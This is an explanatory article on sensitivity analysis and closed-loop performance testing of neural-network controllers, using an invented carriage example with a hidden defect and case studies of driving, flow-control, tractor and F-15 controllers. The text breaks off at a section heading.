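# Sensitivity Analysis and Performance Testing of Neural-Network Controllers

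## What is being tested when a neural network controls a machine?

A neural-network controller is software that turns measurements from a machine into commands for it, using a function fitted to data. Researchers and manufacturers use such controllers to steer cars, help fly aircraft and regulate fluid flows and industrial processes. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a controller's output, or a measure of its performance, changes when an input or a parameter changes. Performance testing scores many runs against a stated requirement and summarises the scores statistically. Control engineers used both methods long before neural networks, on controllers they could write down in a few lines. A trained network instead has thousands of fitted numbers, and it takes some care to say whether a given test measures the fitted function alone or the machine operating under its control.

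### The controller and the loop

Control engineers call the machine or process being controlled the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a car or a chemical reactor. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes the usual arrangement. The controller receives the error, which is the difference between the desired and actual states, and computes a command that should bring it to zero. The plant responds, the sensors report a new state, and the computation starts again. Controller and plant together form a closed loop, in which each command changes the next measurement.

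According to Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, the most widely used conventional controller of this kind adds three terms, which are proportional to the error, its accumulated total over time and its rate of change. The designer chooses a multiplier, called a gain, for each term, and the gains then stay fixed. Gains that are too large make the controller over-correct repeatedly, so that its commands oscillate wildly, while gains that are too small make the response sluggish or even unstable.

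A neural network can replace this formula or supplement it. In a common type called a ReLU network, each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through the function r(x) = max(0, x), the "rectified linear unit". Further layers may take these values as their inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of the last layer. The network therefore computes a function made of straight pieces. Within each region of the input space the output changes at a constant rate, and at the border between two regions the rate can jump. One narrow piece can be far steeper than those next to it.

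### What the requirements say

Training sets the slopes of the pieces. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, use one common method. They solve for the best course of action from many randomly chosen starting states, record the state and the best command at points along each path, and then adjust the network's weights until its commands are close to the recorded ones. In the other main method, reinforcement learning, the engineer writes a reward that scores outcomes, and the training program changes the weights to raise it. With either method, the engineer has no list of the right command for every input, because the recorded examples cover only the sampled states and the reward does not specify commands.

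Conventional controllers don't come with such a list either, but engineers know how to write and check requirements for them. NASA derived an example set for a subsonic airliner by analysing a typical mission, breaking it down into control functions, and assigning to each function the performance figures in federal aviation rules and military specifications. Loop stability has two standard measures. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's amplification can grow before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that would make it unstable. O'Reilly's textbook *Process Control* recommends a gain margin of at least 2.5 and a phase margin of at least 60°, and SAE International's *Aerospace*, the 2007 specification for flight controls on piloted military aircraft, has a table of required margins. Margins are required because designers work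 from a model of the aircraft, and as Rushby points out, the real one has dents, dirt, paint and its own distribution of weight.

*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) contrasts these well-defined requirements with those for adaptive controllers, whose requirements and measures are both hard to define. By "adaptive" Jacklin means controllers that keep learning in flight, like the network he and his colleagues mention that is meant to help an F-15 pilot after damage. The gains of these controllers keep changing, so a margin has no fixed value.

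Part of that objection no longer applies when the weights stay frozen after training, as they usually do in the controllers discussed here. Engineers can then pick an operating point, approximate the network as linear around it and compute the margins in the standard way, but the results hold only near that point.

### Where the system has to work

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define safety validation as ensuring the correct and safe operation of a system operating in an environment. The environment matters because a test result applies to the controller, the plant and a set of conditions together. Someone therefore has to describe those conditions.

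The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system has to work. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) defines one for networks that steer a car from camera images. It has 32 attributes covering road, vehicle, weather and surroundings, with constraints that rule out invalid combinations, such as driving faster than 20 km/h on a steep curved road. The attributes allow more than 2³² combinations. One simulated drive took up to 20 or 30 minutes, so simulating every combination on a single computer would take over 160,000 years at 20 minutes each. The recordings of real driving in the study's test data contained only sunny weather.

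A domain is the set of conditions that can occur, and the operating distribution describes how often they occur in service. A rare condition is a single condition or a combination that seldom occurs under this distribution. Two teams can test the same controller over the same domain and report very different failure rates because one sampled the domain evenly and the other sampled from the operating distribution.

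### The carriage example

An invented controller with a hidden defect, small enough to work out by hand, makes these distinctions concrete. A carriage on a straight track should stand at a target. Its position error e is the distance from the target in metres, and w is a wind reading, expressed as the speed in metres per second at which the wind pushes the carriage along. The network outputs the command

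u = −0.5e − w + b(e)

and the carriage moves according to

de/dt = u + w.

The term −0.5e sends the carriage back towards the target, faster when it is further away. The term −w cancels the wind. The defect is

b(e) = 40[r(e − 2.00) − 2r(e − 2.05) + r(e − 2.10)].

This is a spike 0.1 m wide that rises from zero at e = 2.00 to 2 m/s at e = 2.05 and returns to zero at e = 2.10. It is zero everywhere else. A ReLU network with a single layer of seven units computes the whole command exactly, using two units for e, two for w and three for the spike. The operating domain runs from e = −3 to e = 3. In service, the initial value of e is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 m, and w varies around zero with standard deviation 0.1.

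Put the command into the equation of motion and the wind drops out:

de/dt = −0.5e + b(e).

The carriage can rest wherever the right-hand side is zero. This happens at the target, e = 0, and at two points on the spike. On the rising side, 40(e − 2.00) = 0.5e gives e = 80/39.5, or about 2.025. On the falling side, 40(2.10 − e) = 0.5e gives e = 84/40.5, or about 2.074. After a small push, the carriage returns to 0 or 2.074 but moves farther away from 2.025, so 2.025 separates the starting positions that lead to 0 from those that lead to 2.074.

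| Starting error e (m) | Direction of the command, no wind | Where the carriage ends |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to 2.025 | towards the target | 0 |
| 2.025 to 2.074 | away from the target | 2.074 |
| 2.074 to 3 | towards the target | 2.074 |

A carriage that starts at 3 m covers the first 0.9 m in about 0.7 seconds, runs into the spike and stops two metres short.

The classical margins do not reveal this. Near the target, the controller is a gain of 0.5 and the carriage adds up its commands over time, which produces a lag of 90° at every frequency. Instability would require a lag of 180°, so the gain margin is infinite and the phase margin is 90°, well above the textbook recommendation. Both margins are the same at 2.074, the wrong position, because the loop holds the carriage there just as firmly.

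### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test feeds inputs to the network and checks its outputs, without a plant responding to them. A closed-loop test connects the network to the plant, or to a simulation of it, and checks whether the combination meets its requirements. Ul Haq and colleagues call these offline and online testing. An open-loop test needs an expected output for each input, while a closed-loop test needs only a requirement on the outcome.

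On the carriage, open-loop and closed-loop tests give very different results. Suppose the tester spaces values of e evenly from −3 to 3, sets the wind to zero and marks every command that points away from the target. These bad commands occupy the interval from 2.025 to 2.074, which is 0.8% of the range. A score based on closeness is just as reassuring, because the commands have a correlation of 0.985 with those of a defect-free controller over the same range. But if the carriage is allowed to move from each of the same starting points, every run that starts beyond 2.025 gets stuck. That is 16% of the runs, twenty times the open-loop figure. Most of these runs begin with a good command but fail because the carriage has to cross the interval of bad commands to reach the target.

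In *Offline accuracy is not enough*, Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026) found the same gap in a real network. They simulated a method for reducing friction between a turbulent flow and a wall by blowing and sucking fluid through the wall to oppose the motion a short distance above it. With perfect knowledge of that motion, the method cut drag by about 22.7%. No practical sensor can sit above the wall, so they trained a network to estimate the motion from friction at the wall. On recorded data held back from training, the estimates had a correlation of 0.987 with the true motion, almost the same as the carriage's score. In closed loop, the correlation fell below 0.5 within about five control cycles and reached zero within fifteen to twenty, and the simulation then broke down. The network had been adding a little spurious energy at the finest scales, too little to affect the open-loop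 score. In closed loop, the blowing and suction carried those errors into the flow, which changed the friction readings used for the next estimate.

Cavallazzi and colleagues repaired the controller by removing the finest scales from the command and retraining the network on data from its own closed loop. It then held a drag reduction of 21.0%. The earlier training data, recorded from the ideal controller, had been unsuitable. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, treats this as a general problem, because deploying a network trained offline changes the distribution of states on which it was trained. Reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem because it trains the controller on states that the controller itself brings about.

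In tests by Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues, a network's open-loop accuracy gave some indication of how well a stable controller would perform, but much less of whether it would be stable. They trained sets of networks to stabilise a simulated fluid-like system, measured their accuracy on 66,060 test points and then ran each in closed loop from 100 starting states at the edge of the training region. More accurate networks were more stable on average, yet some very accurate standard networks failed. Among the controllers that did stabilise the system, the more accurate ones also had a lower control cost. The designs that combined a network with a conventional linear term and forced the goal to be a resting point, which a standard network does not guarantee, stabilised every run even when their accuracy was poor.

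In the driving study, Ul Haq and colleagues measured how often open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree by running three publicly available steering networks through 90 simulated scenarios each. A scenario passed open-loop if the average steering error stayed below 2.5°, and closed-loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two results differed in 41, 57 and 54 of the 90 scenarios for the three networks. In one of these scenarios the steering error never reached 1°, but the car still drifted more than 1.5 m off centre, because small errors in the same direction add up as the car moves. The counts depend on the thresholds, and the conversion between degrees and metres depends on an assumed speed and reaction time. But the correlation between the two raw scores, which needs no threshold, was below 0.5 for all three networks.

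Of the 152 conflicting verdicts, 150 were an open-loop pass and a closed-loop failure. Of the 76 scenarios that failed open-loop, 74 also failed closed-loop, and the two exceptions came from roads too short for the drift to build up. An open-loop test could therefore reject these steering networks with little effort, but it was a poor basis for approving them. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the less demanding open-loop test could replace the closed-loop test, and found none where the two agreed with a probability above 71%.

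When a person is part of the control loop, even rejecting a controller for low accuracy on recorded signals is risky, because it may perform better in live use than a more accurate one. *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (2026) compares controllers that turn muscle signals into movement commands, some calibrated to the individual user and some not. The calibrated controllers were more accurate on recorded signals but produced worse trajectories in live use, and accuracy did not predict how often users completed their tasks. This is probably partly because users respond to what the system does, so the same error rate can matter a great deal or hardly at all depending on when the errors occur.

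### Three different questions

However they run the tests, engineers may be asking how the controller's command changes with its inputs, how the system behaves under disturbances they have chosen, or how often the system fails. These similar-sounding questions have quite different answers for the carriage.

Sensitivity measures how much the network's output changes when its input changes. Over nearly all of the domain, the carriage's command changes by −0.5 m/s per metre of error. On the two sides of the spike, the rates are +39.5 and −40.5 m/s per metre. Sensitivity analysis reveals this anomaly only if someone measures at the spike, and it can't establish on its own whether the anomaly does any harm.

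A perturbation sweep is a planned series of tests in which the engineer disturbs inputs or conditions by known amounts. Its result depends on what the engineer chose to vary. In closed loop, the carriage shows no fault at any wind strength, because the wind cancels out of the motion, but varying the starting position exposes the fault as soon as one start lies beyond 2.025 m.

Performance tests measure how often a controller fails, which has to be calculated over the operating distribution. The failure probability is the chance that one run, or one hour of operation, breaks a stated requirement. For the carriage, a run fails if the carriage doesn't settle at the target. Starting errors in service have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, so a start beyond 2.025 m is just over four standard deviations out and occurs in about 26 runs in a million. The controller that fails from 16% of evenly spread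 starts therefore fails in service about once in 39,000 runs.

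## How is a controller's sensitivity to its inputs measured?

The slope of the carriage's command is −0.5 at the target and +39.5 on the rising side of the spike, so the measured sensitivity depends on where the engineer measures it. Local methods give the slope at one operating point. Global methods vary the inputs over their whole range and summarise how the output responds. Both work on any function, and the analyst chooses which output to study. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025), this can be the network's numerical output or a measure of its performance, such as the mean squared error. For a controller, it can be the command or the result of a complete closed-loop run.

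### The slope at one point

The local sensitivity of a command u to an input x is the partial derivative ∂u/∂x, the rate at which u changes when x alone changes slightly. For a controller with several inputs and outputs, these rates form the Jacobian matrix, which has one row for each output and one column for each input.

Software can compute the Jacobian from the network's weights. *NeuralSens* (2020) describes a package that does this with the chain rule, computing a matrix for how each layer responds to the one before it and multiplying these matrices together. Backpropagation, which most training programs already include, performs the same multiplication starting from the output. One backward pass gives the slopes of one output with respect to all the inputs and takes about as much computation as a few evaluations of the network.

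For a ReLU network the calculation is easy to do by hand, because a unit with a positive weighted sum transmits a change in full and a unit with a negative sum transmits nothing. The carriage's network builds the term −0.5e from two units, as −0.5r(e) + 0.5r(−e), and the spike from three more. At e = 1 only r(e) is active among these five units, so the slope is −0.5. At e = 2.02, r(e − 2.00) is also active and adds 40, so the slope is 39.5. At e = 2.07 the next unit subtracts 80, giving −40.5, and beyond 2.10 the last unit adds 40 and returns the slope to −0.5. At the target all three spike units are inactive, so the derivative there is −0.5 with or without the defect.

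Both r(e) and r(−e) have their corners at exactly e = 0. Common software assigns a ReLU unit a slope of zero at its corner, so backpropagation there would return 0 for this network instead of −0.5. Computing the slope slightly to either side of e = 0 avoids this error.

Finite differences avoid the weights altogether. The engineer runs the controller with the input a little above and a little below the chosen value and divides:

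∂u/∂x ≈ [u(x + h) − u(x − h)] / 2h.

This takes two runs per input and works even on a simulator whose code can't be differentiated. The step h is hard to choose because rounding errors spoil the result if it is too small, and the two runs can straddle the feature of interest if it is too large. For example, at e = 2.05, the tip of the carriage's spike, a step of 0.1 m compares the commands at 1.95 and 2.15 and returns a slope of exactly −0.5.

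Slopes with respect to different inputs also have different units, so their raw sizes are a poor guide to which input matters more. The carriage's command changes by 0.5 m/s per metre of position error and by 1 m/s per m/s of wind, which makes the wind look twice as important. Multiplying each slope by the standard deviation of its input in service gives 0.25 m/s for the error and 0.1 m/s for the wind, which reverses the order. An engineer can instead multiply by the input's full range, but the ranking then depends on the range chosen.

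### Repeated steps across the domain

Some global methods repeat a simple local calculation at many places. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, describe the one that Morris devised for models with many inputs. The analyst scales each input to run from 0 to 1 and allows it a few evenly spaced levels. Starting from a random point on this grid, the analyst changes one input at a time by a fixed step Δ and records the elementary effect

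E_j = [f(x with input j changed by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ.

Each run is the starting point for the next, so d inputs need d + 1 runs. The analyst repeats this from r random starting points, for r(d + 1) runs in total, and computes two numbers for each input. The mean absolute effect, μ*, measures how strongly the input influences the output. The standard deviation of the effects, σ, measures how much the effect varies across the input space. A large σ means that the response to the input is curved or that the input's effect depends on the other inputs. The method cannot separate these two causes, according to *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019).

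Morris originally used the plain mean of the effects. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) explains that later analysts added the mean of the absolute values because an input that raises the output in one region and lowers it in another can have a plain mean near zero. Morris used three or four repetitions, and later authors have discussed 10 to 50.

Iooss and Lemaître's example is a formula for the height of a river behind a dyke, with eight inputs. Five repetitions of Morris's method took 45 runs and showed that the overflow responds almost linearly to five of the inputs. For the cost of the dyke, σ is of the same order of magnitude as μ* for several inputs, so their effects are nonlinear or depend on other inputs. Three inputs affected neither result, so Iooss and Lemaître fixed them at their normal values before using methods that need more computation. Engineers often use Morris's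 method in this way. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) also describes a variant that uses extra runs on the inputs that appear unimportant, to reduce the risk of discarding an important one.

This can happen with the carriage. Suppose the tester uses four levels for e (−3, −1, 1 and 3 m) and lets the wind range from −0.3 to 0.3. Every elementary effect of e is then −3 m/s over the full range, every effect of w is −0.6 m/s, and σ is zero for both, so the method classifies the controller as perfectly linear. Using more levels doesn't necessarily help. A grid of 61 levels still misses the spike, because it has points at 2.0 and 2.1 m, where the spike is exactly zero, and none in between.

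Averaging the squares of true derivatives at random points extends this idea and reacts much more strongly to steep slopes. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) connects this average to the variance-based indices described below. For starting errors spread evenly from −3 to 3 m, the average squared slope with respect to e is 0.25 without the defect and about 26.9 with it. Two hundred random points have a 97% chance of including at least one on the spike, but only because the spike depends on a single input. If a second input also had to lie within a sixtieth of its range, 200 points would find the spike about 5% of the time. Over the operating distribution, the average squared slope rises only from 0.25 to 0.28, and a random point falls on the spike about once in 55,000 draws. The steepest slope found in a sample is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which is the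 largest slope anywhere.

### Shares of the variance

Sobol indices divide up the variance of the output, which is the average squared distance from its mean. If the inputs vary independently, the variance splits in exactly one way:

Var(u) = ΣV_i + ΣV_ij + … + V_12…d.

The term V_i = Var(E[u | x_i]) is the part of the variance in u due to input i alone. It measures how much the average of u, taken over all the other inputs with x_i fixed, varies across the values of x_i. The term V_ij is the variance that inputs i and j contribute together beyond their separate effects, and the later terms are the equivalent for larger groups. Dividing V_i by the total variance gives the first-order index S_i.

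Twelve inputs already have 4,095 such terms, so analysts normally compute only the first-order index and a total index for each input. The total index is

S_Ti = E[Var(u | all inputs except x_i)] / Var(u),

the share of the variance that remains, on average, once every other input has a known value. It includes every interaction in which x_i takes part. Suppose a command is the product of two independent inputs that both vary around zero. Each first-order index is then 0, because averaging over one input cancels the effect of the other, but each total index is 1. An engineer who looked only at first-order indices would conclude that neither input matters.

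For the carriage without the defect, the term −0.5e has a variance of 0.5² × 0.5² = 0.0625 and the wind term has a variance of 0.01. Their sum is 0.0725, so the indices are 0.862 for e and 0.138 for w. Because the two terms add, the total indices have the same values. Multiplying each slope by its input's standard deviation, squaring the result and dividing by the sum of the squares also gives these values, so the local and variance-based methods give the same information for a linear controller with independent inputs.

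The defect leaves the indices unchanged to three decimals. It lowers the variance of the command by 0.000013, which moves the index of e from 0.86207 to 0.86204. The spike is tall, but the starting error lies on it in only about 18 of every million runs, and the variance weights each value of the command by how often it occurs. A rare condition therefore barely changes the index, however bad its consequences. The derivative at the target does not reveal the defect because it measures sensitivity only at that point, two metres from the defect.

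The variance-based method still fails to detect the defect when the domain is sampled evenly. If e is spread evenly from −3 to 3 m and the wind varies as before, the index of e is 0.987 both with and without the defect. The spike is part of the response to e, so any variance it causes is attributed to e, which already accounts for nearly all the variance. A Sobol index measures how much of the output's variation an input accounts for, so a steep or wrongly directed response can produce as high an index as a correct one.

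Estimating sensitivity indices takes a long time if each evaluation needs a simulation. Iooss and Lemaître say that estimating the index of one input to within 10% commonly takes 10,000 runs, and that more evenly distributed samples can sometimes cut this by a factor of ten. In *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012), a variance-based analysis of 12 inputs needs at least 14,000 runs, about a hundred times as many as a basic Morris analysis. A trained network can produce 14,000 commands almost instantly, but 14,000 simulated drives of 20 minutes each, the shorter time in the driving study by Ul Haq and colleagues, would occupy one computer for more than six months.

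Analysts therefore often fit a fast approximation, called a surrogate or metamodel, to a limited number of runs and compute the indices from it. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) does this for a simulated nuclear reactor controlled by reinforcement learning, to decide which parameters its model should keep estimating from measurements. Its sampling scheme needs N(2D + 2) evaluations for D inputs, where N is the basic sample size. A surrogate fitted to a few hundred runs will probably smooth over a feature as narrow as the carriage's spike.

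Favaro, Rylko and Quaranta combined the two global methods in *Certification by Simulation of an eVTOL*, which studies a real 7 kg drone that takes off vertically and flies on wings. Its controller is conventional, and the inputs they varied were properties of the aircraft model, such as mass, rotor delay and aerodynamic coefficients. The outputs measured the controlled aircraft's pitch response. They began with 22 uncertain inputs. A first analysis found no significant coupling between pitch and roll, so they dropped the inputs that linked the two and kept 14. They then ranked the inputs with Morris's method, and Sobol indices computed on a surrogate gave very similar results.

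Mass and rotor delay had large values of σ for the damping of the drone's pitch oscillation, so the effect of each depends on its own value or on those of other inputs. Mass accounted for most of the variance in the range of frequencies over which the drone can follow pitch commands. These rankings depend on the ranges assumed for the inputs, such as ±20% for the aerodynamic coefficients. Favaro and colleagues set the ranges partly by judgement because they lacked the measurements needed for a proper distribution. They also ran the frequency analysis on a linear approximation because the full test needed 130 seconds of simulated flight per run.

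### Inputs that vary together

All of these variance shares assume independent inputs, but a controller's inputs are seldom independent because the control loop links them. Position depends on earlier speed, and a measured steering angle depends on earlier commands. Iooss and Prieur (2017) explain in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* that when inputs are dependent, the variance no longer splits in a single way, and the indices are no longer shares of the total.

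Suppose the wind has already pushed the carriage downwind before the controller takes over, so that e and w have a correlation of 0.8. The network is unchanged.

| Measure for the carriage's command | Position error e | Wind w |
|---|---|---|
| First-order and total index, independent inputs | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| First-order index, correlation 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Total index, correlation 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
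| Shapley effect, correlation 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The first-order indices now add up to 1.77, because an analyst who knows the wind also knows a good deal about the position. The total indices add up to 0.23, because one input varies little once the other is known. A total index can therefore be smaller than the first-order index of the same input, which is impossible with independent inputs.

The Shapley effects in the last row come from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint gain fairly among players. The analyst adds the inputs one by one, notes how much more of the variance each one explains, and averages this over all possible orders. The results are never negative and always add up to 1. With many inputs the number of orders becomes enormous, so one of the algorithms that Iooss and Prieur describe samples them at random. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley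 effects estimation* (2026) recommends these effects because they are easy to interpret as percentages, but acknowledges that they have limitations. The paper itself focuses on the inputs that drive failures.

The wind's share has still tripled, from 0.14 to 0.42, although the network has not changed. Shapley effects add up to one, but they describe the controller and its surroundings together. The derivative, which is −1 in both cases, measures how the network itself responds to wind.

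### A small change inside the loop

Everything so far applies to the command on its own or to a simulator that the analyst treats as a closed box. It is also possible to open the loop up and follow a small change through it, step by step. Let x(k) be the state of the plant at time step k, and let θ be a parameter of the controller, such as one weight. The plant and the controller obey

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) and u(k) = g(x(k), θ).

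Write S(k) for ∂x(k)/∂θ, the amount by which the state at step k shifts per unit change in θ. Differentiating the first equation with the chain rule gives

S(k+1) = (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂g/∂x) S(k) + ∂f/∂u · ∂g/∂θ,

or, more briefly, S(k+1) = Φ S(k) + Λ. The matrix Λ is the fresh shift that the altered parameter causes at this step. Φ carries forward the shift that has already built up, partly through the plant's own motion and partly because the controller reacts to the shifted state. The network's Jacobian ∂g/∂x appears in Φ, but only after multiplication by a property of the plant.

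Lippi uses this recursion to analyse how a network trained offline behaves once deployed. If Φ and Λ are constant and all eigenvalues of Φ have a magnitude below 1, earlier shifts shrink at each step and S settles at (I − Φ)⁻¹Λ. If any eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1, the shift generally grows.

This example uses the carriage without its defect, in time steps of 0.1 s, with a gain of 0.51 instead of 0.50. The carriage starts 1 m from the target. The same controller also runs two other plants, which drift away from the target by themselves at a rate of 0.4 or 0.6 times the distance. For these one-dimensional plants, Φ is a single number.

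| Plant | Φ | Shift after 2 s | Shift after 10 s | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift (the carriage) | 0.95 | 7.5 mm | 0.6 mm | fades |
| Drift 0.4 | 0.99 | 17 mm | 37 mm | fades |
| Drift 0.6 | 1.01 | 24 mm | 268 mm | grows |

The controller and its gain error are identical in all three rows, so an open-loop measurement of the network would give the same result each time, even though the effect on the machine after ten seconds differs by a factor of more than 400. The effect also depends on the type of error. A constant offset of 0.01 m/s in the command does not fade on the original carriage, because Λ stays at 0.1 instead of shrinking as the carriage nears the target. The carriage comes to rest 2 cm from the target, which agrees with 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2 cm for each 0.01 m/s.

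The recursion is also a local method, since it describes only tiny changes around one run. For example, any run of the carriage that starts between −3 m and +2 m gives the same values of S with or without the defect. Lippi's simulation involves a joint with nonlinear stiffness and a network trained only on small movements. When the joint had to make larger movements, the computed sensitivity reached about 4 × 10¹⁴, with Jacobians estimated by finite differences. The system diverged in 64 of 100 runs, but Lippi reports this value for a run in which the joint settled at an offset. The simulated joint also could not move beyond 5 radians. A sensitivity that large indicates that the linear approximation has failed, so it can't be used to predict how far the joint will move.

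Control engineers use the letter S for something else again, the sensitivity function of a linear loop:

S = 1/(1 + L),

where L is the combined amplification of controller and plant at a given frequency. It gives the relative change in the closed-loop response for a small relative change in the plant, and it also shows which disturbances the loop weakens or amplifies. Designers commonly keep its peak between 1.3 and 2. For the carriage, L is 0.5 divided by the frequency, with a lag of 90°. At 0.05 radians per second the size of S is about 0.1, so a 10% error in the model of the plant changes the response by roughly 1%, and S never exceeds 1 at any frequency. The classical function sorts effects by frequency and is mainly about errors in the plant, while the recursion follows an error in the controller over time. Both depend on a linear approximation, and near the target neither contains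 any trace of the spike.

### A steering network on another tractor

A real controller shows the same dependence on the plant. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, took a 253-weight steering network, trained by reinforcement learning for a simulated tractor with quick steering, and connected it to a simulation of a research tractor with slower steering. The delay before the wheels begin to react rose from 0.2 to 0.45 seconds, and the time constant of their response rose from 0.2 to 0.75 seconds. The average sideways error was less than 1.4 cm on the original tractor, but the new one strayed more than 2 m from the path on 352 of 512 test paths.

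Oksanen computed the network's Jacobian for driving along a straight line. Before the final squashing function, the output changes by −2.40 per metre of sideways error and −6.81 per radian of heading error. Combining these slopes with an exact linear model of the new tractor gave a damping ratio of zero, so an oscillation, once started, neither grows nor dies out. Equivalently, Φ has eigenvalues of magnitude 1. Multiplying all the gains by a common factor stabilised the loop only for factors between about 1.1 and 2.5, and with the best factor tried, 170 of the 512 paths still failed. The balance between the gains was wrong for the slower steering, and scaling them all together could not correct it.

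This local closed-loop analysis predicted the results of complete runs surprisingly well. Claude Fable 5.1, a language model from Anthropic, tried ten times to correct the weights without any simulation, producing ten different controllers. The better damped the linearised loop was, the fewer paths failed, with a rank correlation of −0.98. Ten controllers on one simulated machine are a small sample, but the open-loop accuracy scores in the previous section were much weaker predictors.

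Oksanen also tested whether language models could interpret such a network from its numbers. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both computed its slopes by hand to two or three digits. When the test asked for the effect of each individual weight, GPT-6 Astra declined to fill in 252 of 253 rows, giving the reason that the closed-loop effect of one weight cannot be judged locally. The recursion supports that reasoning. Changing a weight changes ∂g/∂x, but whether this moves the eigenvalues of Φ towards or away from stability depends on ∂f/∂x and ∂f/∂u, which are properties of the tractor.

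The question has an answer. A test of closed-loop reasoning asked for the direction of each weight's effect on stability, but not the size. GPT-6 Astra was right on all 248 rows that Oksanen scored, and Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 227. Each model took the test once, on one small network.

Both models correctly left the remaining five rows blank, because those weights have no effect on the loop linearised about straight driving. One is a constant that cancels out of the command everywhere. The other four multiply the curvature of the path, which is zero on a straight line, so a sensitivity measured there does not show their effect in a bend.

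## Can sensitivity analysis reveal the cause of a failure?

An engineer can compute slopes and variance shares for a controller that has never failed. Once some runs have failed, the engineer can also compare their inputs with those of the runs that passed. This comparison can narrow the search for a fault considerably, but it seldom identifies the fault on its own.

### Comparing failed and passed runs

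Ratto, Pagano and Young (2007), in *Factor Mapping and Metamodelling*, describe a common technique for this, Monte Carlo filtering. The analyst draws random values for all the inputs at once, runs the model with each set of values, and sorts the runs into those that met the requirement and those that didn't. For each input, the analyst then compares the two groups using the Smirnov statistic,

d = max |F_pass(x) − F_fail(x)|,

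where F_pass(x) and F_fail(x) are the shares of passed and failed runs in which the input was no greater than x. The statistic is 0 if the input has the same distribution in both groups and 1 if the groups don't overlap at all. A significance test then gives the probability that a difference of this size would arise by chance.

Suppose the tester draws 1,000 starting errors for the carriage evenly between −3 and 3 m, with the wind varying as it does in service. About 162 runs fail. All the failed runs start above 2.025 m and all the successful ones start below it, so d is 1 for the position error. The wind in the failed runs is ordinary, with a d of about 0.07, which is typical of chance for groups of this size.

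The filter identifies exactly which starts fail, but it does not locate the defect, which is a spike between 2.00 and 2.10 m. Of the failing starts, 92% are beyond the spike. At 2.5 m, for example, the command is −1.25 m/s with a slope of −0.5, the same as without the defect, so an engineer who examined the network there would find nothing wrong. To find the spike, the engineer has to follow a failed run until the carriage stops.

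In some cases the filter does help engineers choose controller settings. Ratto and colleagues tried it on a simulated chemical reactor with a conventional controller that adjusts the coolant. They drew the proportional gain and a scaled version of the integral gain evenly between 0 and 10, and checked whether the reactor was stable near its set temperature. The Smirnov statistic was 0.84 for the proportional gain and 0.19 for the integral gain. Every run with a proportional gain above about 5 was stable, whatever the integral gain. When they also varied the reactor's physical properties, some runs were unstable where the original calculation had predicted stability, so they suggested starting with a proportional gain above 6 and an integral gain below 4.

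### The fault in the F-15 model

In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) applied Monte Carlo filtering to a research model of an F-15 flight controller and found no such safe range. In this model, neural networks that keep learning in flight add corrections to the commands of a conventional controller. The model had no deliberately planted errors. Thompson and colleagues had no requirements document, so they wrote their own failure criteria, such as a roll rate above 200 degrees per second, a jump of more than 5 degrees in sideslip between time steps, or an output that became infinite or undefined (NaN, for "not a number").

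The researchers varied eight gains of the conventional controller and three learning gains of the networks, dividing the range of each into five bins. Testing every combination of bins would have taken 5¹¹ runs, or nearly 49 million, so they used 487 sets of values, called test vectors, which together included every combination of bins for any three parameters. Each run simulated ten seconds of flight while the pilot's controls moved back and forth in all three axes at once. Slightly over half of the runs failed, producing undefined numbers.

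A machine-learning program then searched for rules, involving up to four parameters, that made these failures more likely. Only one parameter, a gain in the conventional roll controller, had a significant effect on its own. Its nominal value was 0.5, and the tests had varied it from 0.1 to 0.6. Fewer than 10% of the runs succeeded when the gain was between 0.54 and 0.60. Over the rest of the range, failures were almost as common as successes, and no interval was safe.

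The suspicious interval covers only 12% of the range. If the values were spread evenly, about 58 of the 487 runs fell inside it, so at least three-quarters of the failures must have occurred outside it. If an engineer had assumed that the roll gain was the cause and kept it below 0.54, the controller would still have failed in about half of the runs.

Thompson and colleagues next reran the same 487 test vectors without the networks, and none produced undefined numbers. This result and the one for the roll gain pointed to the network that corrects the roll command. They recorded that network's inputs and outputs during a simulation and soon found a time step at which every input was an ordinary number but the output was undefined.

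To find out why, they used a model checker, a program that systematically explores the states software can reach. It had run out of memory on the first pass through the complete simulation, but it could handle the code of the roll network alone. Starting from the recorded inputs, it produced a trace of the calculations that led to the undefined output. The code had passed a value to an exponential function without checking its size. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, an exponential overflows to infinity once the exponent exceeds about 709. A later step, such as subtracting one infinity from another, can then give an undefined result. Limiting the value before it reached the exponential eliminated the failures.

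A higher roll gain may have made the overflow more likely by enlarging the signals that reached the network, which would explain the statistical result. But the filter had no access to the code, and the 11 parameters it compared did not include the exponential. Thompson and colleagues didn't establish whether the missing limit was a flaw in the original design or an implementation error.

### Making failure the output

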